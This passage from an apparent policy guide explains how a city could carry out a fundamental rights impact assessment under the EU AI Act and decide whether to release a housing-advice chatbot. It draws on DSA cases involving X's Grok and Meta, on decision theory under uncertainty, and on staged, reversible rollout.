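The European Commission has also drafted the questionnaire that deployers will fill in. It published the draft on 16 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft turns the six parts of Article 27 into questions, and an explanatory notice covers who must answer them and when. The Commission also invited deployers to try the template on their own systems, which should show whether an ordinary housing department can complete it. It plans to let deployers fill in the template on its AI Act website.

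The amended Act applies the high-risk rules to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the rules begin. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the assistant counted as high-risk and opened in April 2027, the city might run it for more than three years before the Act required an assessment. By then the city would have closed its telephone line, and the assistant would be much harder to give up.

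### Rating the risk to each right

The six parts set out what a deployer should write about but not how to judge whether a risk is serious. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, May 2026) offers a method for judging this. The note is for scientists who apply for EU research money and the experts who review their proposals. Its advice is not official EU guidance, but Mantelero designed the method to fit the AI Act.

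Assessors first describe the system and its setting, then choose the rights it could affect. For each right, they judge the likelihood of harm by how probable it is and how many people it could reach, and the severity by how grave the harm would be and how hard it would be to repair. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the scale has four levels (low, medium, high and very high) and that the method doesn't convert the results into numbers or average them across rights.

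*APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes free software that the Catalan data protection authority released in October, based on a similar model from a working group that Mantelero led. Users first answer questions about the system, starting with its objective. They then select the fundamental rights, give each one four ratings, enter the measures they will take and rate the risk again. The risk that remains after those measures is the *residual risk*.

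The city's team could start with the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial, which Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. A tenant who misses a hearing because of the assistant loses the chance to be heard. The scoping answers would record that about 2% of conversations concern eviction, or 2,000 a month, that many of these tenants have no other adviser, and that the court never learns why a tenant stayed away. The ratings might look like this:

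| Judgement | Before changes | After changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for each tenant who asks about eviction | Medium | Low | 6 failures in 3,000 tests at first, then none in 3,000 |
| Number of people exposed | High | High | Still about 2,000 conversations a month |
| Gravity | Very high | Very high | The tenant may lose a home without being heard |
| Difficulty of repair | High | High | Reopening a case takes legal help and may come too late |

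The labels mean little until the team defines them. Here "medium" probability means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, a range the city would have to choose and write down. The team must also say which event it is rating. Six failures in 3,000 is a rate of 0.2%, which sounds small for one conversation but means about four failures in a month of 2,000 conversations. One assessor, rating a single conversation, could call the probability "low" while another, rating the whole month, calls it "very high", even though they agree on the facts.

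Keeping the four ratings separate also helps the city decide what to do next. Its changes to the assistant improved only the first rating. To improve the last, it could pay for a duty lawyer who asks the court to reopen cases quickly, which would help tenants harmed by mistakes the tests missed.

The ban on averaging guards against a more serious error. Suppose the team rated the risk to three other rights as low and the risk to a fair trial as very high. If it scored the levels from 1 to 4, the average would be

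(1 + 1 + 1 + 4) ÷ 4 = 1.75,

which is below medium. Storing residents' data securely does nothing for a tenant who has lost a hearing, so the low ratings shouldn't make the very high one look better. The lack of a total has a cost, since a city with 30 systems can't simply rank them by score. It can still sort them by their worst-rated right, which is probably a better guide to where its lawyers should look first.

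Mantelero also explains why a *data protection impact assessment* is not enough. EU law requires one when handling personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and in theory it covers rights other than privacy. In practice, he finds, the people who write these assessments pay limited attention to those other rights and justify their conclusions in the language of data protection. For example, the assistant could store every conversation lawfully but still cause tenants to go to court a week late.

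The July amendment makes this problem a little more likely. Where a data protection assessment already meets part of Article 27, deployers may now refer to it or copy the relevant parts. This sensibly avoids describing the same database twice, but a hurried official could copy the whole analysis and leave out the court hearing.

### The Digital Services Act and Grok

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), has required assessments for longer, so it gives some idea of how such duties work. Every year, very large online platforms must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include the spread of illegal content and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being. They must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks before they launch it.

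In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress real people, including children, in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. A tester could have checked for this failure with one photograph and a one-line request.

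The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) shows that the case covers X's risk assessment as well as the sexual deepfakes themselves. Investigators are examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, and whether it sent the Commission a separate report before launching the features that critically affected the platform's risks. X may have broken Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2) of the Act, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

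The Commission had not announced an outcome when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026. Her study found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. X did assess the spread of child sexual abuse material in general. In one report it called this a "highly adversarial area" but rated the risk as low because it judged its controls sufficient.

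If Vergnolle is right about the law, X made its worst mistake before anyone rated a risk, when it left the product that caused this harm out of its reports. Even careful estimates of likelihood and severity would then have missed the harm. The city could make the same mistake by assessing the assistant's written answers but forgetting a new feature that reads photographs of court letters.

A second case shows that regulators will also examine the reasoning inside an assessment. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), also from 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta didn't properly assess how severe and probable the risk was, or analyse tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos of public figures. The risk stayed largely the same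 over Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can reply, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

This kind of scrutiny is slow. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach even preliminary findings. The threat of a fine may make the next company more careful, but it did not protect people who lost money in the meantime.

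### Self-assessment and outside review

Both EU laws leave the first assessment to the organisation that wants to use the system. That organisation knows the system best, but it also has a launch date, a budget and a reason to find the risks acceptable. Many people working with high-risk AI also don't know how to assess or reduce these risks systematically, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), which interviewed providers, deployers and experts.

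One remedy is to let outsiders check the work. Under the amended Act, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. This helps most after someone complains. To find problems earlier, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose *assurance* by people outside the team that builds and runs a system, in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). They distinguish it from an audit, which usually takes place after release and looks for failures in the system's output. Assurance also covers how people designed and managed the system, can begin before release, and is meant to improve the system.

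In their framework, an outside reviewer interviews everyone from managers to the people affected, compares the system with a table of good practice, and writes a report with recommendations. The researchers tried it on a company's tool for tagging documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the framework can find problems specific to each system. But they ran both trials themselves, and they call for longer and larger studies. A third-party reviewer may also not be independent if the provider chooses and pays them, because they may want to be hired again. The city could choose the reviewer itself and agree in the contract to publish the report.

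Critics also worry that people will fill in the form without thinking. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist. A brief from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU (2025) argues that an assessment should provoke debate and be able to stop a deployment. A team could complete even the 64 pages of the DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the rights and data protection assessments, without changing the assistant. According to Rijo, the university where Mantelero works concluded from trials of the Catalan model that assessors could avoid long checklists.

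A short online form might free the housing department to spend its time on the difficult questions, or it might let someone finish in an afternoon by choosing "low" from a series of menus. The Commission could make the second outcome less likely by requiring evidence beside every rating, such as the number of tests and failures. A reviewer could then reject a "low" rating supported only by a sentence in the provider's brochure.

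Publishing the assessment would help too, since tenants may notice harms that officials overlooked. Article 27 requires deployers to notify a regulator, but not to publish the full assessment. Other provisions of the 2024 Act require public authorities to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. A tenants' group might learn from the summary that the city considered the risk of wrong advice, but probably not that it tested only questions written in formal English. CECU wants deployers to publish the results. Deployers may have fair reasons to withhold some details, such as prompts that would help people misuse the system, but these seldom justify hiding the list of harms or the number of failed tests.

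The hardest criticism to answer is that a form directs attention to the harms listed on it. Under Article 27, the deployer identifies affected groups in the third part of the assessment and covers the risks to those groups in the fourth, so a group missing from the third part will probably be missing from the fourth as well. *Proposing PaFRIA* addresses this with a process in which affected people take part in the assessment, which could add missing groups if the consultation is more than a formality.

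Some effects don't fit neatly under any right. If the assistant weakens the pressure to simplify benefit rules, no individual resident can easily claim that the city violated their rights. Mantelero's note partly addresses this by combining the rights assessment with an ethical one, which also covers whether a system is acceptable to the communities where it will operate. The city can do something similar by adding a page for effects that fit nowhere else, with an owner and a review date for each. An official would then have to check after six months whether the benefit rules had become any simpler.

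## Deciding whether to release when probabilities are missing

After finishing an impact assessment, the city knows much of what could go wrong with its assistant, and it has rates from testing for some of the harms. It may still have no idea how likely the assistant is to have a serious fault that no test revealed, but it has to decide whether to release it anyway. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and the rules can lead to different decisions on the same facts.

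### Three rules and three answers

Suppose the city can open the assistant to everyone, open it but have staff answer all questions about deadlines, or not release it. The assessors consider two *states*, or ways things might turn out. In the low-harm state, wrong advice is rare and residents usually catch it. In the high-harm state, the assistant has a fault that regularly misleads tenants. The invented figures show units of net benefit per month compared with the current advice service.

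| Option | Low harm | High harm | Expected value if high harm has a 10% chance | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 100 | −200 | **70** | −200 | 200 |
| Release with staff answering deadline questions | 60 | −20 | 52 | −20 | **40** |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 100 |

Bold figures mark each rule's choice. Expected value favours full release. *Maximin*, which picks the option with the best worst outcome, favours no release. *Minimax regret*, which picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, favours the limited release. An option's regret in a given state is the difference between its yield and that of the best option in that state. In the low-harm state, the limited release yields 60 and full release yields 100, so the limited release has a regret of 40. In the high-harm state, its regret is 20.

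Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, advise removing any *dominated* option, meaning one that another option matches or beats in every state and beats in at least one. This step is almost uncontroversial. The limited release would dominate releasing the assistant with a printed warning instead of staff, which would be worth 50 or −60. None of the three options in the table is dominated. Dominitz and Manski think there are reasonable rules for choosing among such options, but no single best one.

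### Expected value with an estimated probability

If *p* is the chance of high harm, full release is worth 100 − 300*p* and the limited release 60 − 80*p*. They are equal when

220*p* = 40, so *p* ≈ 0.18.

Full release therefore stops being the best option once the chance of high harm exceeds about 18%. The rule is practical because the city needs to know only whether that chance is above or below 18%. Assessors who disagree about whether it is 2% or 10% don't need to settle the disagreement, since both are below the threshold.

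They do need some basis for the estimate. If the 10% comes from the provider, the city should allow for the provider being wrong. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that for people who aren't experts, the possibility of expert error may be most of the risk. Suppose the city sees one chance in four that the provider's estimate is worthless, and would otherwise guess 50%. The overall chance is then

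0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.20,

and the limited release leads by 44 to 40.

A city that can't settle on one number may be able to give a range. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe a doctor who knows only that a patient's chance of illness lies between two bounds and must choose between two treatments. Minimizing the largest regret then means comparing the middle of the range with the threshold at which the treatments are equally good. If the city puts the chance of high harm between 5% and 40%, the middle is 22.5%, so the limited release beats full release. (No release does worse than either by this measure.)

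Hansson also questions the usual argument for expected value, which is that it gives the best results in the long run. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because random variation averages out over many accidents. But a single choice between a 0.1% chance of 50 deaths and a 10% chance of one isn't repeated, so the outcomes can't average out.

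The table concerns one fault that would affect all 100,000 of the city's monthly conversations together, so even at that volume the city will get either 100 or −200, never the expected value of 70. The averaging argument works better for a government that applies the rule to dozens of unrelated systems.

### When maximin and minimax regret make sense

Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, without probabilities or amounts, but following it means being extremely cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option worth 7 or 6 and another worth 15 or 5. Someone following maximin picks the first, giving up a possible 8 units to avoid losing 1. In the city's case, following maximin means giving up a possible gain of 60 to avoid a possible loss of 20.

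Defenders of maximin therefore limit when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, set four conditions:

1. The decider has no reliable probabilities.
2. The decider cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The city may well lack reliable probabilities, and faulty advice about deadlines is a realistic possibility. But the city cares a great deal about a gain of 60, which could mean hundreds of families receiving money they would otherwise have missed. It may also find a loss of 200 unacceptable but a loss of 20 acceptable. Under Gardiner's conditions, the city therefore has a case for rejecting full release, but not for choosing no release over limited release.

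Minimax regret is less cautious because it counts lost benefits, but it requires amounts and not just a ranking. Its choice can also change when an option nobody would choose is added. Suppose someone proposes letting the assistant file claims without any human check, for a gain of 400 or a loss of 400. Regret in the low-harm state is now measured against 400, and the largest regrets become 300 for full release, 340 for the limited release and 400 for each of the others. The rule switches to full release, although the original three options have not changed. Before using this rule, the city should remove options it would never adopt.

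### Fixed limits

Some losses seem too serious for any number of satisfied residents to outweigh, which is also why assessors shouldn't average the risks to different rights. Martin Peterson's rule, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, excludes every option that has any chance of an outcome below a fixed level. If the city sets the level at −100, this rule excludes full release, and the city needs another rule to choose between the remaining two options.

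Like an absolute duty, this rule needs a minimum probability, or it would rule out the telephone line too. The philosopher Robert Nozick saw no principled way to set one within a theory of rights. Under such theories, even stealing a pin is a violation. Since no harm is too small to count, it is hard to see why any probability should be.

Regulators choose numerical limits anyway. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a risk of death low enough to disregard are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and describes these as levels people accept rather than scientific limits. The city's figure would also be a political choice. Its main advantage is that officials will find it harder to bargain away a published limit in the week before a launch.

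### Who bears the harm, and whether they agreed

Each figure in the table adds together gains and losses for different people. The city could separate tenants facing eviction from everyone else:

| Option | Group | Low harm | High harm | Expected value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | Tenants facing eviction | 5 | −295 | −25 |
| | Other residents | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Release with staff answering deadline questions | Tenants facing eviction | 10 | −70 | 2 |
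| | Other residents | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The totals are the same as before, but full release now looks like a transfer. Other residents gain in both states, while the tenants can expect to lose.

Hansson objects that standard risk analysis permits such transfers without comment. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory that a repairman could stop, at a 90% risk of dying in an explosion. Releasing the gas outside instead would expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% risk of death each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes and 10 if the gas is released, so minimizing expected deaths means sending him. Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse to send the repairman because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights, though he doesn't claim that sending him is wrong.

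In his view, probabilities and outcomes are not enough to judge a risk, because it also matters who takes or imposes the risk, whose life is at risk, and who profits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) sets out a position based on his work, in which everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but other considerations can override that right, since otherwise nobody could drive. Drivers expose one another to similar dangers, and all benefit from being able to drive. More generally, imposing a risk on someone can be acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

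Full release fails this test for tenants facing eviction on the figures above, and the limited release narrowly passes. The test covers the whole system of exchange, so the city could argue that these tenants gain enough from other services to make up for the assistant's effect on them. But it would have to show this, perhaps by paying for the duty lawyer who reopens their cases.

Requiring everyone's actual consent to a risk would give each resident a veto over every car and chimney in the city. Asking what people would agree to in a fair negotiation doesn't settle the matter either, because reasonable people use different rules for choosing under uncertainty. Consent is still useful for comparing options. A tenant who knows the assistant's error rate and can phone an adviser instead has some choice about the risk, though the tenant's children have none. If the city closes the telephone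 line, ticking a box marked "I understand" gives the tenant very little choice.

### The value of keeping options open

The table covers one month and leaves out what the city could learn in that time. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision-maker is uncertain, expects to learn more and has an option with irreversible results, the reversible options should be given extra value, called the *quasi-option value*.

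Suppose one month of use would reveal which state the city is in, and the chance of high harm is 10%. If full release means closing the telephone line for the year, the city can't act on what it learns, and the year's expected value is 12 × 70 = 840. If it starts with the limited release, it can open fully after a month in the low-harm state and withdraw in the high-harm state:

52 + 11 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0) = 1,042.

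The limited release is now well ahead, even though the city judges only by expected value and gives losses no extra weight. The advantage comes entirely from the irreversibility of full release. If the city kept the telephone line and could withdraw the assistant after a month, starting with full release would be worth 70 + 990 = 1,060, slightly more than starting with the limited release. Withdrawing the assistant would not undo the harm to tenants in that first month.

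Greater uncertainty raises the value of being able to withdraw. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how firms adopt AI, compares immediate deployment with waiting and with a pilot whose losses are bounded. If the possible results spread further around the same average, the value of immediate deployment doesn't change, but waiting and the pilot are worth at least as much as before and often more. In the city's case, outcomes of 150 and −650 would still average 70 a month at a 10% chance of high harm. But a city able to withdraw after the first month could then expect 135 a month instead of 90, because it would keep the larger gain and avoid the larger loss.

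A limited release has this value only if it produces the missing information. If staff answer every deadline question themselves, the city learns nothing about how well the assistant would have answered. The city could instead let the assistant draft each answer, and then record how often staff have to correct the drafts.

### Outcomes nobody listed

The table includes only states the assessors thought of. Dominitz and Manski (2026) add a "none of the above" state and give every state a weight between 0 and 1 for how possible the decider considers it. These weights are not probabilities and needn't add up to one. Nobody knows what each option would yield in the unlisted state, but the decider may be able to put bounds on the difference between two options' outcomes in that state.

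For example, give the low-harm and high-harm states weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so that full release leads the limited release by 70 − 52 = 18. Suppose the city judges that a surprise would make full release worse than the limited release by between 200 and 1,000 units. If the unlisted state has a weight below 18/1,000, or 0.018, full release is still better across that whole range. If the weight is above 18/200, or 0.09, the limited release is better. Between those weights, the method does not determine which release is better.

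The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin see a case for precaution in choices like this, where people understand one option well and the other could bring mostly unpleasant surprises. Dominitz and Manski admit that decision makers may find it hard to weight the unlisted state, and they have not yet studied whether people find the idea useful in practice. Even so, the calculation shows that it would take little to overturn a lead of 18.

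### The precautionary principle and the burden of proof

The *precautionary principle* comes in many versions. In the weak version that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version came from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in the United States. It calls for precautions even where the science is incomplete, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

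In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the principle as common sense, since people buy smoke alarms without proof that there will be a fire. He rejects the strong version, in which any scientifically plausible risk justifies strict controls, because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". For example, strict testing of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but deprives other patients of good ones, and a ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, and in particular feel losses more keenly than benefits they never received.

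His objection applies to the bottom row of the city's table. The zeros for no release describe the present service, in which some tenants already miss hearings while they wait for an adviser. A newspaper would report an eviction caused by the chatbot, but probably not one caused by an engaged telephone line. The service may also get worse. If two advisers are about to retire and the city can't replace them, no release might be worth −30. Maximin would then favour the limited release, assuming the worst outcome of that release stayed at −20.

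Supporters of precaution point out that regulators have often waited for proof of harm until it was too late to prevent severe damage, as with asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that many involved no regulation. He found that most of the rest involved restrictions that did little damage and were fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin.

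Another reason not to make the public prove harm is that a small increase in a common harm can be statistically undetectable. Hansson compares substances that each cause disease in 5 of the 1,000 people exposed to them. Doctors can identify the victims if the disease is otherwise almost unknown, but if the disease is common and its rate rises from 10% to 10.5%, nobody can tell the increase from chance. Similarly, if 10% of tenants already miss their hearings, an assistant could cause 5 more in every 1,000 to miss theirs without anyone being able to prove it.

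Conventional significance tests don't solve this. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the usual practice of allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10–20% chance of missing a real effect. Nothing in the theory justifies those figures, and they stay the same whether a mistake makes someone lose their home or wastes ten minutes of their time.

Putting the burden of proof on the provider also gives it a reason to look for problems, whereas under a rule of "safe until proven otherwise" it benefits from not looking. The provider can meet this burden by showing that the system meets a stated standard, such as a failure rate on eviction questions that is probably below 1 in 1,000. It need not prove absolute safety, which nobody could do. People who object could have the lighter burden of describing a plausible way for the harm to happen.

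Steel answers the charge of paralysis with a consistency test. A precaution can't be justified by a version of the principle that also rules it out. If the city rejects any option when there is credible evidence that it would make tenants lose their homes, it must apply the same standard to the telephone line. If every option fails, the standard is too strict to use, and the city must choose a less demanding safety target or require stronger evidence before it acts.

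Sunstein's alternative in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005) is to weigh costs against benefits. In the essay *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Brian Tomasik also prefers expected value to a one-sided burden of proof, but thinks expected value justifies great caution about new and transformative technologies. In the city's case, weighing costs against benefits favours the limited release once the chance of high harm passes 18%, and a consistent form of precaution could favour it too. The two approaches differ most when nobody can estimate that chance. The provider should then carry most of the burden of proof because it has the data, the model and the means to run more tests.

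### Commitments to make before the results arrive

People who want to launch can usually find a rule that favours launching, so the city should choose its rule before it sees the results. It should also write down what would stop a release. For example, it might define high harm as more than 10 dangerous answers a month in 2,000 conversations about eviction (0.5%), and require 600 test questions with no failures before full release. An assistant that failed at that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing.

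The city should also limit the number of attempts. If the provider makes small changes that don't help and retests with 600 new questions each time, the same assistant has about a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The city could allow one retest and require the provider to explain what it fixed.

Warnings without numbers need the same treatment. When OpenAI let good trial figures outweigh its testers' unease about GPT-4o, it was comparing measurements with a feeling, and a feeling will usually lose if nobody has decided beforehand how much it counts. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, with weak evidence leading to research and stronger evidence to disclosure or controls. The city could commit itself to a scale like this:

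| Warning | Response |
|---|---|
| A tester is uneasy but can't say why | Full release waits while the team tries 100 similar prompts on the old and new versions |
| Two testers separately report the same problem, or an adviser describes a plausible way for a tenant to lose a home | Only the limited release may go ahead until tests settle the question |
| Tests reproduce the problem in questions about eviction | No release until the provider fixes it and advisers repeat the tests |

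A named manager could be allowed to depart from the scale, but only with written reasons that the city publishes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall's version of precaution supports acting on weaker evidence when the response will produce more evidence. That suits the upper rows, where the response to a vague worry is mostly to find out more.

False alarms will sometimes delay a good system. In the low-harm state, each month of limited instead of full release loses 40 units, so every warning that delays full release should come with a deadline for finishing the tests.

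## Releasing in stages and being ready to reverse

However well the city tests its assistant, it will learn some things only after residents start acting on the answers. The first users are therefore, in effect, part of an experiment. Releasing in stages keeps the experiment small at first, but that protects people only if somebody notices any harm and can stop it.

### Conditions for an acceptable experiment

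In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer, was experimental, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is partly experimental because engineers have run power stations for more than 50 years but have hardly begun to store the waste, which must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

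Experiments on people usually require informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this requirement works badly here, because nobody can find and ask everyone a technology might affect. When the risks are unknown, the information people would need to consent also doesn't exist. He instead examined how three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, apply four principles of medical ethics, and adapted the results into 16 conditions for introducing a technology. The last column applies these conditions to the city assistant.

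| Principle | Conditions | What the city could do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to get the knowledge; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containment of risks; deliberate scaling up; flexibility, with no lock-in; no loss of resilience | Finish offline tests first, start with 1% of traffic and keep the telephone line |
| Doing good | Reasonable expectation of social benefits; clear responsibilities | Estimate how many families will claim money they now miss, and name the person who can stop the trial |
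| Respect for persons | Information for subjects; approval by democratically legitimate bodies; influence over the experiment; freedom to withdraw | Tell residents it is a trial, ask the elected council to approve it, consult tenants and let anyone choose an adviser instead |
| Justice | Exclusion, extra protection or particular benefit for vulnerable people; fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversible harm or, failing that, compensation | Have advisers check answers about eviction, and repay people who lose money |

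A council's approval replaces each resident's consent. A majority could vote to put a few people at risk for everyone else's convenience, so the remaining conditions under respect and justice are meant to protect those few.

Almost any provider could meet the condition about benefits, which requires only a reasonable expectation of some benefit. Van de Poel asks for no more because he thinks people seldom know enough about an experimental technology to weigh its benefits against its risks. He also treats all 16 conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. The conditions can conflict. For example, if the city keeps tenants facing eviction out of the trial to protect them, it learns nothing about how the assistant affects them.

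### What a trial is worth

Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, express such conflicts as a sum. The value of an evaluation is

E(information gain) − Σ *w*ⱼ E(harmⱼ) − E(cost).

E stands for expected value, because a team has to forecast all three quantities before it runs the evaluation. The harms are those the evaluation itself causes, such as loss of privacy, and the weight *w*ⱼ expresses how much a harm of kind *j* matters. In principle, the team chooses the evaluation with the highest value. Gupta and colleagues don't expect anyone to calculate this exactly, but they use the formula to identify where such decisions go wrong.

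Expected harm is an average over everybody, so it can be low even when one group faces a high risk. Suppose a trial of 5,000 conversations harms five people, a rate of 1 in 1,000. If all five were among the 100 people who asked about eviction, the rate for that group was 1 in 20. A trial can also leave groups out. Of 130 AI medical devices approved in the United States, 93 had no evaluation at more than one site, so their results might not hold for patients elsewhere. Organisers of clinical trials try to reach under-represented patients by rewriting recruitment materials and paying for transport. The city could provide interpreters, which would raise the cost of the trial but make its results apply to more residents.

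People also disagree about whether a trial does harm. For a week in January 2012, Facebook varied the ranking of posts for more than 600,000 users without telling them, to test whether their friends' emotions affected theirs. Critics objected that Facebook had deliberately given some users a gloomier feed. Others replied that people often object to a company randomly assigning users to two versions in order to compare them, even when they would accept the company giving either version to everyone. Asking for volunteers would have avoided part of the dispute, but volunteers may differ from other users.

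In medicine, an independent review board settles such questions before a trial begins. For example, guidelines allow placebos for disorders with no proven treatment and in trials where patients risk at most temporary discomfort or delayed relief. A city could ask for a similar review of its trial. Residents who kept the present advice service would be a fair comparison group, but closing the telephone line to make more residents use the assistant would be hard to defend.

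Legal liability can persuade a company to pay for safer tests. Car makers run crash tests with dummies that cost roughly $100,000 to $1 million each. They have a reason to do so because US courts began in the late 1960s to hold them liable when a car's design made injuries worse, even if a driver's mistake had caused the accident. Gupta and colleagues contrast these crash tests with Tesla's tests of automated driving on public roads, which involved several fatal crashes. Critics wanted more offline testing first. If the city's contract makes the provider pay for harm during the trial, the provider has a similar reason to test longer beforehand.

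To use the formula, someone still has to decide how much information is worth one family's lost benefit. Gupta and colleagues suggest valuing information by how much it improves what the team does next. On that view, a trial that can't change any decision has no value, and the city shouldn't expose anyone to it. They also mention setting a maximum expected harm. The city could then choose the most informative trial below that limit without deciding how much harm the information is worth, but it would still have to justify the limit.

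### The size of the first stage

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 harms a resident, but the city doesn't know this. The chance of at least one harmful case in *n* independent conversations is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| One month at | Conversations | Chance of at least one harmful case | Average number of people it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of traffic | 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 5% of traffic | 5,000 | 99% | 5 |
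| 100% of traffic | 100,000 | Almost 100% | 100 |

The 1% trial has a 37% chance of producing no harmful case. The 5% trial almost certainly produces at least one, but harms four more people on average. If discovering the fault would spare *H* people later, the 1% trial prevents a net average of 0.63*H* − 1 cases of harm, and the 5% trial prevents 0.99*H* − 5. The larger trial is better when *H* is above about 11. A month of full release would harm 100 people, so the larger trial is much better here.

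This comparison avoids the problem of finding a common scale only because both sides count the same kind of harm. If the city learned from the trial that residents misread the word "notice", it could not convert that lesson into lost benefits as easily. The comparison also assumes that five people's losses are acceptable if they spare a hundred others. Under van de Poel's conditions, the city would at least owe those five compensation.

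The city can learn from a harmful case only if someone recognises and reports it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe how cases are lost before they reach a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. If each step loses half the remaining cases, only 1 in 16 reaches the city. The chance that the city hears of at least one harmful case then falls from 63% to 6% in the 1% trial, and from 99% to 27% in the 5% trial, so a month without complaints would be very poor evidence of safety.

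Collecting near misses can make up for some of this. Suppose that for every resident who suffers harm, nine others get an equally bad answer but notice before it harms them. If the city also collects those cases, and still hears of only 1 in 16 overall, its chance of learning about the fault in the 1% trial rises from 6% to 46% without exposing any more residents to the system. Other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for this, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

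Harm can also take time to appear. A tenant who wrongly believes that no deadline applies may discover the mistake three weeks later, after the court has ruled. During those three weeks, the assistant would harm an average of 0.7 more people at 1% of traffic and 70 more at full release. The city should therefore wait at least three weeks after each stage before judging the results.

Small stages reveal little about how the assistant handles rare, serious subjects. At 1% of traffic, it would have only about 20 conversations about eviction in a month. If it gave dangerous answers in 0.5% of them, the chance of seeing even one would be about 10%. The city can learn more at less risk by having the assistant draft answers for advisers to check before tenants see them.

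### What each stage needs

The city could plan four stages, with invented thresholds:

| Stage | Who receives the answers | What the city needs before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Advisers, who correct each draft before sending it | Completed offline tests |
| 1% for a month | Residents, while advisers still check answers about deadlines | 300 drafts in a row with no dangerous mistake, and a successful rehearsal of switching off |
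| 5% for a month | Residents, with the same checks | A three-week wait, and an explanation for every known harm and near miss |
| All traffic | Residents, without routine checks | Another three-week wait, 600 eviction questions with no failures, and enough advisers to take callers back |

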